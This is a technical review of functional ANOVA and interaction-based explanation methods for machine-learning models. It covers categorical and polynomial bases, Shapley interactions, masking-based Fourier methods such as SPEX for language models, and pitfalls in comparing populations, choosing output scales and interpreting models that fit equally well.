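The product runs over the inputs in S. The sign sᵢ(xᵢ) is +1 if xᵢ is the chosen category, −1 if it is the last category and 0 otherwise. The term p(x_S) is the probability of the combination of values x_S. When we average φ over one of its inputs with the others fixed, the probabilities cancel and leave two terms of equal size and opposite sign, so the average is zero.

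In Model B, the function for the pair is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the two common kinds of house and −1/0.1 = −10 for the two rare ones. The interaction must be a multiple of this function. To find the multiple, we divide the bonus for being both big and well placed, 400 − 200 − 250 + 150 = 100, by the sum of the four inverse probabilities, 25. This gives 4, so the interaction is +10 for common houses and −40 for rare ones, as before. The interaction is four times as large for the rare houses because they are a quarter as common.

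With more inputs or categories, we find the coefficients of these explicit functions by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each possible combination of values. Ferrere and colleagues consider this feasible for up to about 10,000 combinations. The full decomposition took half a second for a data set with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one with 12,960.

Real data usually contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations of input values, so the list of functions is longer than necessary, and many different selections from it reproduce the model exactly. Ferrere and colleagues go through the list in order, from the constant to main effects, pairs and larger sets, and keep each function that is not a linear combination of those already kept. If two inputs are identical in the data, this procedure attributes their whole effect to the one listed first. They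 point out that this ambiguity comes from the data and affects any additive explanation.

Missing combinations also cause a problem that the paper does not account for. The two terms in the average cancel only if both combinations occur. In the paper's example with two binary inputs, the combination (1, 1) never occurs, and the function for the pair averages −1 instead of zero. Main effects are unaffected because every individual category occurs, but the claim that the formula gives a valid decomposition for any distribution is wrong for interactions. The error does no harm in this example, because main effects are enough, as with sex and pregnancy, and the procedure drops the pair. With larger tables, the procedure can keep functions that violate the constraint. The paper measures orthogonality only in a synthetic test whose distribution met TreeHFD's assumptions. The error there was about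 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² for TreeHFD.

The experimental results depended heavily on the model. For a model that classifies mushrooms by 22 categorical inputs, main effects reproduced the predictions almost perfectly and took 0.3 seconds to compute, but three larger problems were harder.

| Data set | Inputs | Model | Variance reproduced by main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | random forest | 45% |
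| Results of Dota 2, a video game | 113 | deep neural network | 36% |
| Poker hands | 10 | transformer | 0.3% |

The poker model classified 98 per cent of hands correctly. A hand's class depends on how the cards match, so a single card gives almost no information about the class.

For a network that recognises handwritten digits from black-and-white pixels, 674 main-effect functions reproduced 54 per cent of the variance in the predicted probability of a 3. Adding interactions raised this to 77 per cent with 2,500 functions and 86 per cent with 10,000, which took 15 minutes. Ferrere and colleagues tested interactions only between nearby pixels to keep the search manageable, so interactions between more distant pixels may account for some of the remaining 14 per cent.

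### Polynomials for continuous inputs

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs in the categorical formula with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1. The first two are x and (3x² − 1)/2, up to constants. Each has a different degree, and all of them except the constant one average to zero over the interval. For each set S of inputs and each choice of a degree of at least 1 for every input in S, they define

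ξ(x) = constant × ∏ P(xⱼ) / p(x_S)

where P(xⱼ) is the Legendre polynomial of the chosen degree for xⱼ and p(x_S) is the joint density of the inputs in S. The density again cancels when we average over one input, and what remains is the integral of a Legendre polynomial, which is zero.

They prove that these functions form a Riesz basis under Stone's condition that the density stays between two positive constants throughout a box. Every function with finite variance therefore has exactly one expansion in the ξ, and a small change in the function changes the coefficients only a little. The component for S is the part of the expansion that uses S. The condition on the density rules out missing combinations of input values, so they cannot cause problems here.

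An expansion can have infinitely many terms, so the estimator keeps only main effects, or main effects and pairs, with polynomials up to degree 10. It takes a sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them, and works as follows:

1. It rescales each input to lie between −1 and 1.
2. It estimates the density of each input, and of each pair if needed, with a short series of Legendre polynomials. It replaces values below a small threshold, usually 0.01, because dividing by them would produce huge numbers.
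3. It computes all the functions ξ at the data points and selects the useful ones with a standard criterion for choosing regression terms.
4. It finds their coefficients by least squares.

This method is fast and, unlike TreeHFD, works for any model. Computing main effects and pairwise interactions took about 11 seconds on a data set of 20,640 California districts with eight inputs. Computing main effects alone took about half a second on a census data set of 48,842 people.

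The number of terms limits what it can include. With d inputs, polynomials up to degree M and components of up to K inputs, the number of candidate terms is the sum of C(d, k) × Mᵏ for k from 0 to K, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d. For the superconductor data, with 81 inputs and M = 10, this gives:

| Components included | Candidate terms |
|---|---|
| main effects | 811 |
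| main effects and pairs | 324,811 |
| up to three inputs | 85,644,811 |

The data set has 21,263 rows. Including pairs would give 15 times as many unknowns as rows, and storing the values of ξ at the data points would take about 55 gigabytes. Ferrere and colleagues used only main effects for these data. Screening the pairs first would reduce the number of terms but might lose an interaction.

The theorem concerns the exact expansion. Ferrere and colleagues present the estimator as a proof of concept and do not analyse how far the estimated components are from the exact ones. Errors can come from the omitted terms, the estimated densities and the finite sample, and nobody has yet worked out how they combine. The density condition can also fail. A normal input violates it even after rescaling, because its density falls to zero at both ends of the interval. In the experiments, the largest cosine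 between an interaction and one of its main effects (their correlation, since both have mean zero) was just under 0.1, which is small but larger than the values for TreeHFD.

### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Another approach is to fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to the predictions of the black-box model. The additive imitations of COMPAS are surrogates. Fitting a surrogate requires only the black-box model's inputs and predictions, but the surrogate's terms aren't automatically the components of the functional ANOVA.

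*ORACLE* divides each input into bins and fits a surrogate to a neural network's predictions by least squares. The surrogate consists of a constant, a table for each input and a table for each pair of inputs. *ORACLE* then centres the tables so that each main effect and each row and column of an interaction averages to zero. It ranks the pairs by the root mean square of their interaction tables.

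The centring gives every bin the same weight, however many data points it contains. For Model B, this produces an interaction of +25 or −25, the value it would have if the four kinds of house were equally common, even when big houses are mostly in good locations. The paper defines its target with the conditional recursion and describes the components as mutually orthogonal, though they are orthogonal only when the inputs are independent. With correlated inputs, an analyst could keep the fitted tables and purify them with weights from the data.

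According to the paper, ORACLE recovered known interactions more accurately than sampling-based Shapley methods on designed experiments and on tabular data with a small or moderate number of inputs. It was less suitable for the internal representations of images and text, whose individual coordinates have no clear meaning.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a common implementation of GA2M, can also serve as a surrogate. In tests on data with a known answer, Bénard found that an EBM trained on the outcomes estimated most components about as well as TreeHFD. But it also gave non-zero curves to the two irrelevant inputs, because they were correlated with the relevant ones. As the sample grew from 10,000 to 40,000, the error of these curves stayed near 0.025 for the EBM but fell from 0.002 to 0.0006 for TreeHFD. EBMs trained on two halves of the superconductor data gave different curves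 for the same input.

Some surrogates exclude certain interactions by design. GAMI-Net, a neural network made of one-input and two-input parts, considers an interaction only if its inputs have main effects. Bénard notes that it would therefore miss the interaction x₃x₄ if those two inputs were independent with mean zero.

### The variance left unexplained

For all these methods, we can add up the estimated components and compare the sum g(x) with the model's prediction f(x). The unexplained share of the variance is

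E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The share of the variance in a model's predictions that a decomposition reproduces measures its fidelity to the model, not the model's accuracy. On a nutrition data set, Bénard's boosted trees explained only 20 per cent of the variance in the outcome, but TreeHFD reproduced 97 per cent of the variance in the trees' predictions.

The unexplained share comes from both higher-order interactions and the method's errors. One way to separate the two is to decompose a model that has no higher-order interactions. Ferrere and colleagues applied their estimator to boosted trees and to EBMs, which contain only main effects and pairwise interactions. Bénard decomposed boosted trees for three of the same data sets.

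| Data set | Boosted trees, TreeHFD | Boosted trees, Legendre estimator | EBM, Legendre estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| California house prices | 1% | 14% | 11% |
| Superconductors | 1% | 14% (main effects only) | 12% (main effects only) |

On the California data, the Legendre estimator missed 11 per cent of the variance of an EBM, which main effects and pairs describe exactly. That 11 per cent is all estimation error, so most of the 14 per cent it missed for the boosted trees is probably estimation error too. A polynomial of degree 10 may be too smooth to follow the sharp changes in price around the big cities. Low-order effects therefore probably account for more of the variance than the 85 per cent or more that Ferrere and colleagues reproduced. The TreeHFD figures also suggest this, although the two papers used different settings for the trees.

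The share should be computed on data not used in the fit, because least squares with thousands of terms can also fit accidental patterns. Ferrere and colleagues report it for the entire data set, including the points they used for fitting.

The components can still be wrong when the unexplained share is low. All four ways of writing the AND function reproduce it perfectly, but their main effects differ. An analyst should therefore also check the correlation between each interaction and its main effects, as Bénard does.

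Ferrere and colleagues argue that an explanation should not aim to account for 100 per cent of the variance, because the last few per cent are mostly noise that makes the curves harder to read. This is reasonable for a plot meant to show general trends, but a model's noise still affects its decisions, and an average over all cases can hide large errors in a few. If 1 per cent of the variance is unexplained and all of it comes from one case in a thousand, the decomposition differs from the model's predictions for those cases by about three standard deviations of the model's output. Someone auditing a model should therefore look at the largest individual errors as well as the average.

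## Shapley values and interaction graphs for single predictions

At a single input point, each component of the functional ANOVA is a number, and these numbers add up to the model's prediction. There are usually too many of them to read, so Shapley values reduce them to one number per input by dividing each joint effect among the inputs involved.

### Dividing each component equally

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies this rule to a prediction, with the inputs as the team. The value function v(S) gives the expected prediction when we know only the inputs in S. We reveal the inputs one at a time, and an input's Shapley value is the change in v when we reveal it, averaged over all possible orders.

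Suppose the inputs are independent and v(S) = E[f | x_S]. Then v(S) is the sum of the components for all subsets of S, so a component f_S enters the sum once we have revealed every input in S. The credit for it goes to whichever of these inputs comes last, and each is equally likely to do so. On average, they share the component equally:

φᵢ(x) = Σ f_S(x_S) / |S|

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i. For three inputs, φ₁ = f₁ + ½(f₁₂ + f₁₃) + ⅓f₁₂₃, which Herren and colleagues also obtain by expanding Shapley's original formula. The constant belongs to no input, so the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

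For example, the Ishigami function returns 10.7 at x₁ = π/2, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = π, which is 7.2 above its average of 3.5.

| Component | Value | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.9 | 2.9 | | |
| x₂ | −3.5 | | −3.5 | |
| (x₁, x₃) | 7.8 | 3.9 | | 3.9 |
| Total | 7.2 | 6.8 | −3.5 | 3.9 |

If we change x₁ to −π/2, the interaction becomes −7.8 and the Shapley value of x₃ falls to −3.9, although x₃ has not changed. A plot of an input's Shapley values against the input therefore usually shows a scatter instead of a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, attribute this scatter to the interactions included in each input's Shapley value.

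### The choice of value function

Equal sharing works for any value function v, because the inclusion-exclusion formula splits v into one piece for each set of inputs. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends. They are the functional ANOVA components if v is the conditional expectation and the inputs are independent. Herren and colleagues note that earlier versions of their paper did not clearly distinguish Harsanyi dividends from functional ANOVA components.

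With correlated inputs, one prediction can have several sets of Shapley values. "Observational" SHAP uses conditional expectations, and "interventional" SHAP uses partial dependence. Ferrere and colleagues describe a third kind, which divides the components of the generalized functional ANOVA. The table compares the three for f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0.5, so each method divides 1.5 between the two inputs.

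| Value function | Piece for x₁ | Piece for x₂ | Piece for the pair | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditional expectation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Generalized components | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

If the inputs were independent, all three methods would give each input a Shapley value of 1.

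Many applications use a simpler value function that sets the unknown inputs to fixed reference values. The pieces are then the components of the anchored decomposition. Herren and colleagues show that with several reference points, each input's Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values for the individual points.

### What single scores hide

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent random signs and let f = 2x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₂x₃. When all three inputs are +1, the output is −1. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are both 2/2 − 3/3 = 0, and that of x₃ is −3/3 = −1. Yet flipping either x₁ or x₂ alone changes the output from −1 to +1. Bordt and von Luxburg warn of such cases, in which an input takes part in several interactions with different signs and still has a Shapley value of zero.

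Two functions can also have the same Shapley values at a point but respond differently when an input changes. At x₁ = x₂ = +1, both x₁x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ equal 1, and each input has a Shapley value of ½. Flipping x₁ to −1 lowers the first function to −1 and the second to 0.

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove that SHAP can answer every question about a class of functions only if none of the functions contains an interaction. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it predicts as well as the black-box model, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that data set. When classifying bird photographs, they found a large gap in predictive performance between the two kinds of model.

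The check is less conclusive when inputs are correlated. Enouen and Liu use conditional expectations and prove that, under these, only some additive models are free of interactions. A large gap is therefore a good reason for doubt, but a small gap does not guarantee that the conditional scores are free of interactions.

Interactions also explain why different methods disagree about the same prediction. *GRANITE*, by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), classifies effects by how much of the interactions they include, following *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024). A "pure" effect leaves out all interactions, a "partial" effect such as the Shapley value includes a share of them, and a "full" effect includes them entirely. In one of their examples, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ is normal with mean zero and x₂ is independently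 +1 or −1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x₁ is 0, its Shapley value is 1.5x₁x₂ and its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Herbinger and colleagues split the data into regions where the methods agree. Within the region where x₂ = +1, all three effects are 3x₁.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Instead of splitting the data, an analyst can report joint effects up to a chosen size. The Shapley interaction index of a pair starts from the quantity

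v(T with both) − v(T with xᵢ) − v(T with xⱼ) + v(T)

where T is a set of other inputs that we already know. It averages this quantity over all choices of T, with weights like those of the Shapley value. In terms of components, the pair receives fᵢⱼ in full, half of every three-way component that contains the pair, a third of every four-way one, and so on.

If we simply added these scores to the ordinary Shapley values, we would count the interactions more than once. The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg adjust the scores of smaller groups so that the total remains correct. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and with n equal to the number of inputs they are the components themselves. For x₁x₂x₃ with independent random signs, all equal to +1, they are:

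| Largest group scored | Each input | Each pair | All three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓ | | |
| 2 | −⅙ | ½ | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the three pairs receive a total of 1.5, so the single inputs must total −0.5. Their negative scores do not mean that these inputs lower the prediction. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids negative scores here by giving each pair ⅓ and each input 0. Readers cannot tell from either index's scores alone that the function has only a three-way interaction.

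These differences disappear if the chosen size is large enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interactions among more than n inputs, the n-Shapley values, the Shapley–Taylor index and a regression-based index called Faith-Shap all return the same components. This holds for interventional SHAP even when the inputs are correlated, but for observational SHAP only when they are independent. The components' variances add up to the total variance only when the inputs are independent. As a test, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on US census data about travel and computed its SHAP values with the standard software. For the input they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

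Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg used a checkerboard function, which consists of a single interaction, and estimated each average from 100 to 1,000,000 samples. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely and detect a seven-way interaction reliably, but measuring the seven-way interaction would have taken too many samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed false interactions among fewer features.

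### Graphs of a single prediction

The Python package shapiq computes Shapley interactions and can draw them as a network. Each input is a node, and each pairwise score is an edge whose colour shows its sign and whose thickness shows its size. For the Ishigami prediction above, the nodes for x₁, x₂ and x₃ have the values 2.9, −3.5 and 0, and the edge between x₁ and x₃ has the value 7.8. These values and the constant add up to the prediction.

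Unlike a FANOVA graph, which describes the whole model, this graph describes a single prediction, so an edge can be absent for one prediction and large for another. For example, the Ishigami graph has no edge at x₁ = 0 because sin(x₁) is zero. If the inputs are independent and there are no interactions beyond pairs, the average squared value of an edge over all cases equals its weight in the FANOVA graph. The two can differ when three or more inputs interact. For the product of three random signs, each edge is always +½ or −½, so its average square is ¼, while its FANOVA weight is 1.

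Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, built their experiments on shapiq. One example uses 2,048 model calls to explain the output of SigLIP-2, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The inputs are image patches and pieces of the text. A positive score for a patch and a word means the two raise the match score more together than separately. Scores for individual patches and words cannot show which word goes with which patch.

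In related tests on CLIP, a similar model, they explained 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 inputs each. Seventy inputs have 2,415 possible edges, so a readable graph can include only the strongest. For CLIP they used Banzhaf interactions, which weight all sets T equally, as if we revealed each of the other inputs with probability one half.

### Keeping and masking words

We can't average words, so explanation methods for language models usually replace some words with a mask symbol and record how the output changes. The output has to be a number, such as a classifier's score for one class. For a model that writes text, the number can measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked text.

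Suppose we keep each word with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and let zᵢ be +1 if we keep word i and −1 if we mask it. The words of a sentence depend on each other, but the masks are independent by construction, so we can apply the ordinary functional ANOVA to them. Each component has to average to zero over both values of each of its masks. The only functions of this kind are multiples of the product of the masks, so the decomposition is

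f(z) = Σ F(S) × (product of zᵢ over all i in S)

where the sum runs over all sets S of words. This is a Fourier expansion for binary inputs. It has one coefficient F(S) for each set, and the square of the coefficient is the variance of the component.

Consider a text of two words. The output is 0 if we mask both words, 1 if we keep only the first, 1 if we keep only the second, and 4 if we keep both. Measured from the fully masked text, each word adds 1, and the joint effect is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. This is the anchored decomposition, with the masked text as the anchor. The Fourier expansion is

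f = 1.5 + z₁ + z₂ + 0.5z₁z₂

The coefficient of the interaction is 0.5 instead of 2 because unmasking a word changes its z by two units, from −1 to +1, which gives a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 for a pair. Both numbers describe the same interaction, which accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 2.25, or 11 per cent.

The Shapley values also depend on the reference point. If the reference is the masked text, each word receives 1 + 2/2 = 2, and the two scores add up to the full output of 4. If it is the average output of 1.5, each word receives 1 + 0.5/2 = 1.25.

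In longer texts, the joint effect of two words measured from the fully masked text is computed with all other words masked, whereas the Fourier coefficient averages over all ways of masking them. The Fourier coefficient is also less sensitive to noise. Measuring the joint effect of five words from the masked text means adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier expansion for this reason. Formulas in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) can then convert its coefficients to the other scores.

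### Finding the few large coefficients

A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, including about 8 trillion for groups of five words. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the masks in a pattern that combines all the coefficients into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the queries with some of the words flipped in each mask, which reverses the sign of a coefficient if an odd number of the flipped words belong to its group. The pattern of sign changes identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code identifies the damaged bits of a message. SPEX does this with three mask patterns, because coefficients that share a sum in one pattern can be separate in another.

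With the settings in the paper, SPEX needs about 3,840 × log₂(n) model calls for n words, or about 38,000 calls for 1,000 words. Earlier methods that score every possible interaction could handle only about 20 inputs.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, while SPEX finds that they act as a pair. In HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods. In a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three marked sentences.

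They also examined a mistake by the language model GPT-4o mini. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley heads towards five people, and pulling a lever would save them. In the altered version, the trolley heads away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered this version wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Using SPEX, Kang and colleagues found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", lowered the score of the correct answer. They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the familiar puzzle. The interaction is consistent with this, but it comes from a single prompt. Testing reworded versions of the puzzle would give more direct evidence.

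ProxySPEX uses a second regularity to reduce the number of model calls. Butler and colleagues found that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups with one word fewer usually do too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80 per cent of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one input at a time. ProxySPEX therefore masks the text at random, trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output from the masks, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set.

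Butler and colleagues tested between 2n log₂(n) and 8n log₂(n) masks for n inputs, which gives the following ranges.

| Task | Inputs | Model explained | Model calls per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT | 4,096–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | 768–7,168 |
| DROP (questions about paragraphs) | 256–512 words | Llama-3-8B | 4,096–36,864 |
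| Matching images and captions | 60–85 patches and words | CLIP | about 700–4,400 |

Fidelity here is measured by R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the explanation reproduces on new random masks. ProxySPEX scored about 15 to 25 per cent higher than a lasso regression on single inputs, and the lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew. On the sentiment and image tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. SHAP did much worse than the lasso on such tests. Its R² values were below zero, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This is partly because the test does not match SHAP's purpose. Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text, and random masks almost never leave the full text intact.

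SPEX can fail if many coefficients are large, and ProxySPEX does worse if higher-order interactions occur without lower-order ones, as in the product of three random signs.

ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, also trains boosted trees on random masks, but it computes Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from the trees. When the trees are deep, this takes much less time than extracting Fourier coefficients. ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in the part of the output that the trees miss and add them as a correction. The correction becomes noisy for large groups and many inputs, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. In tests on 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it worked with more than 1,000 inputs. Many of the models explained in the tests were boosted trees, which could favour the method, but it kept its advantage on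 language models and other neural networks.

Other recent work supports the sparsity assumption. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the interactions in language models are large and that most are close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) approximates a model's output with AND terms, which take effect when all the words in a group are present, and OR terms, which take effect when at least one is. A few of these terms closely matched the output across masked versions of a text.

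The paper therefore treats these terms as the model's "primitive inference patterns". The close match shows that the terms compactly describe the outputs, but a different mechanism inside the model could produce the same outputs. The number of terms also depends on which kinds we allow. If the output is 1 when at least one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, a single OR term describes it, while AND terms alone need three.

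### The cost of masking

Making the masks independent avoids correlation among the inputs, but the model may still have to extrapolate. If we keep each of 256 words with a probability of one half, nearly every masked text retains between 100 and 156 of them, scattered among mask symbols. Such texts may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so its output for them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary sentences. A high R² does not rule this out, because it measures fidelity on the same kind of masked text.

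If we kept more of the words, we would show the model more natural text, but we would need more model calls to measure interactions equally well. If we keep each word of the two-word example with a probability of 0.9, the interaction's share of the variance falls from 11 to 2 per cent, although the four outputs are the same.

Masking whole sentences, as in the HotpotQA tests, leaves the remaining sentences intact and reduces the number of inputs, but it cannot reveal interactions between words in the same sentence, such as "never" and "fails".

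## What a decomposition can say about the data and the world

The components and edges describe a prediction function. In an engineering simulation, that function is itself the object of study. With a model fitted to data, analysts often want to know whether the variables interact in reality, for example whether a car's brand changes how its age affects insurance claims. Inferring this from the function requires further assumptions, each of which can fail.

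### Comparing two populations

The components depend on the input distribution. An interaction can shrink as its inputs become more correlated, and when x₂ = x₁ the data do not determine how to split the main effects between the two inputs. This dependence also complicates comparisons between two populations.

If fewer patients die in hospital K than in hospital H, K may treat healthier patients or provide better care. Economists separate such explanations with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two averages into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcome. It assumes this relation is linear. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if we use the functional ANOVA components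 of a flexible model instead.

In the example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ in both populations. The inputs are independent and have mean zero, except that x₁ has mean μ in K. The average outcome is therefore μ higher in K, entirely because the inputs are distributed differently. For each component, the method subtracts H's version from K's and averages the difference over H's inputs. This average is meant to measure how much the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. The relation is the same in both populations, so every entry in the last column should be zero.

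| Component | In H | In K | Apparent change in the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | μ | +μ |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − μ | −μ |
| x₂ | x₂ | x₂ | 0 |
| (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two errors cancel, so the total attributed to a changed relation is correctly zero. But an analyst who looks only at x₁ would wrongly conclude that its relation to the outcome differs between the populations.

Interactions can show false changes too. Quintero and colleagues demonstrate this for ALE with the function x₁x₂, whose inputs have means of 1 and 0 in H, and 0 and μ in K. If the inputs are independent, the average outcome is zero in both populations. Yet the main effect of x₁ shows a change of μ, and the interaction shows a change of −μ. The functional ANOVA gives the same result here.

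They prove that the functional ANOVA avoids such errors only if K's components, apart from the constant, also average to zero over H. For an additive function of independent inputs, this means each term must have the same average in both populations. If the two input distributions differ at all, the decomposition will make such an error for some function.

They also prove that, for inputs with countably many values and under smoothness conditions, a decomposition that never makes this error cannot depend on the input distribution. They conjecture that this extends to continuous inputs, and that for every non-constant function there are two populations for which the generalized functional ANOVA makes the error.

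Such populations exist whenever the decomposition does. K's components, excluding the constant, add up to f minus its average over K. The average of this sum over H is the average outcome in H minus the average outcome in K. If that difference is not zero, at least one component must show a false change. The error therefore occurs whenever different inputs to the same function produce a gap that an analyst would want to explain.

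The problem does not arise if we use one distribution for both decompositions, because equal functions then have equal components. Hooker's original method does this with a uniform distribution, but it can average over predictions where there are no data. An analyst could also use the pooled distribution of the two populations, but each hospital's model would still have to extrapolate to kinds of patients that only the other hospital treats.

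### The scale of the output

Let x₁ and x₂ be two risk factors, each 0 or 1, and suppose the log-odds of a disease are −3 + 2x₁ + 2x₂. This function is additive. To convert log-odds L into a probability, we compute 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which gives 0.047 for people with neither factor, 0.269 for people with one, and 0.731 for people with both. The interaction contrast is

0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24

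If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the interaction accounts for 5.8 per cent of the variance in the probabilities. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the graph has an edge on the probability scale but none on the log-odds scale.

The contrast also depends on the baseline risk, even if both factors keep the same effect on the log-odds.

| Baseline log-odds | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Contrast |
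|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.953 | −0.24 |

Studies in three regions with these baselines could therefore report a positive interaction, no interaction and a negative interaction, even though the log-odds follow the same rule in all three regions.

The right scale depends on how people will use the result. Someone who wants to prevent as many cases as possible needs probabilities. At the lowest baseline, removing the first factor lowers the risk by 0.46 for people who also have the second, and by 0.22 for people who don't. An insurer that multiplies rating factors to set a premium needs the logarithm of the claim rate, because its tariff is additive on that scale. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) uses this scale for motor insurance and log-odds for credit data.

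### Interactions that change from model to model

A fitted model can contain interactions that are absent from the process behind the data. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of 50,000 cases from an additive function. An additive model trained on these data had a root mean squared error of 0.02, while two neural networks had errors of 0.14 and 0.46. Each layer of a network mixes all its inputs, which introduces combinations that the true function lacks. The explanation curves for the two networks differed from each other and, in places, from the true curves. Tan and colleagues attribute these differences to the networks rather than to the explanation method, because the additive model recovered the true curves almost perfectly.

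Many different models can fit the same data well, which makes it unclear which one to interpret. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. He suggested combining the models, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that many different combinations may also fit well. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) gives an example in which ten models had nearly identical accuracy, but one input's importance ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20.

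Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, studied interactions in this way. They trained a neural network on COMPAS data about reoffending and looked for other models whose loss was at most 0.05 higher. They generated these models by retraining from different random starting points, perturbing the network's weights, or rescaling its inputs as far as the loss limit allowed. Their score for a pair of inputs is the increase in loss when they replace both with random values, minus the sum of the increases when they replace each alone.

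For all five pairs in the main comparison, every method gave both positive and negative scores, but the width of the range varied greatly. For age and race, rescaling gave a range about 200 times as wide as retraining did. The wide range shows how much the score can vary within the loss limit, while the narrow one is closer to what an analyst would see after retraining the network. The score also does not measure only interaction, because it can be nonzero for an additive model with correlated inputs.

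Gao and Sun measured how well interactions reappear when the same learning algorithm sees new data. They train two models on separate parts of a data set. For each pair of inputs, they compute a table of average predictions from each model and remove the row and column means, which leaves the tables r₁ and r₂. The share of the first pattern that the second model reproduces is

θ = ⟨r₁, r₂⟩ / ⟨r₁, r₁⟩

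where the brackets stand for the weighted average of the products of matching cells. If the second model has the same pattern at half the strength, θ is 0.5. If its pattern is unrelated, θ is near zero.

They applied this to 678,013 French motor policies with nine rating factors, using boosted trees and five random splits of the data. The strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, had an average θ of 0.90. The interaction between vehicle age and region was also among the strongest, but its θ averaged 0.10 and never exceeded 0.21. In the split they examined closely, each model had learned regional corrections for new cars based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region, and these corrections mostly did not match across models. An analyst with only one model would have seen a strong edge between vehicle age and region and had no reason to doubt it.

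Eleven of the 36 pairs passed Gao and Sun's full test, which also requires a minimum strength, in at least four of the five splits. These included all five interactions that an earlier actuarial study had identified. The results were much less stable on two credit data sets, where the boosted trees predicted no better than an additive model. On average, the test kept 2 of 253 pairs on the first data set and 5 of 253 on the second. Of the pairs kept in at least one of two splits, an average of only 5 per cent were kept in both for the first data set, and 21 per cent for the second.

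A coarser description can be more stable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents a model that gives an input separate curves in different regions if that input interacts with others. In stability tests, most inputs kept the same structure across resampled data.

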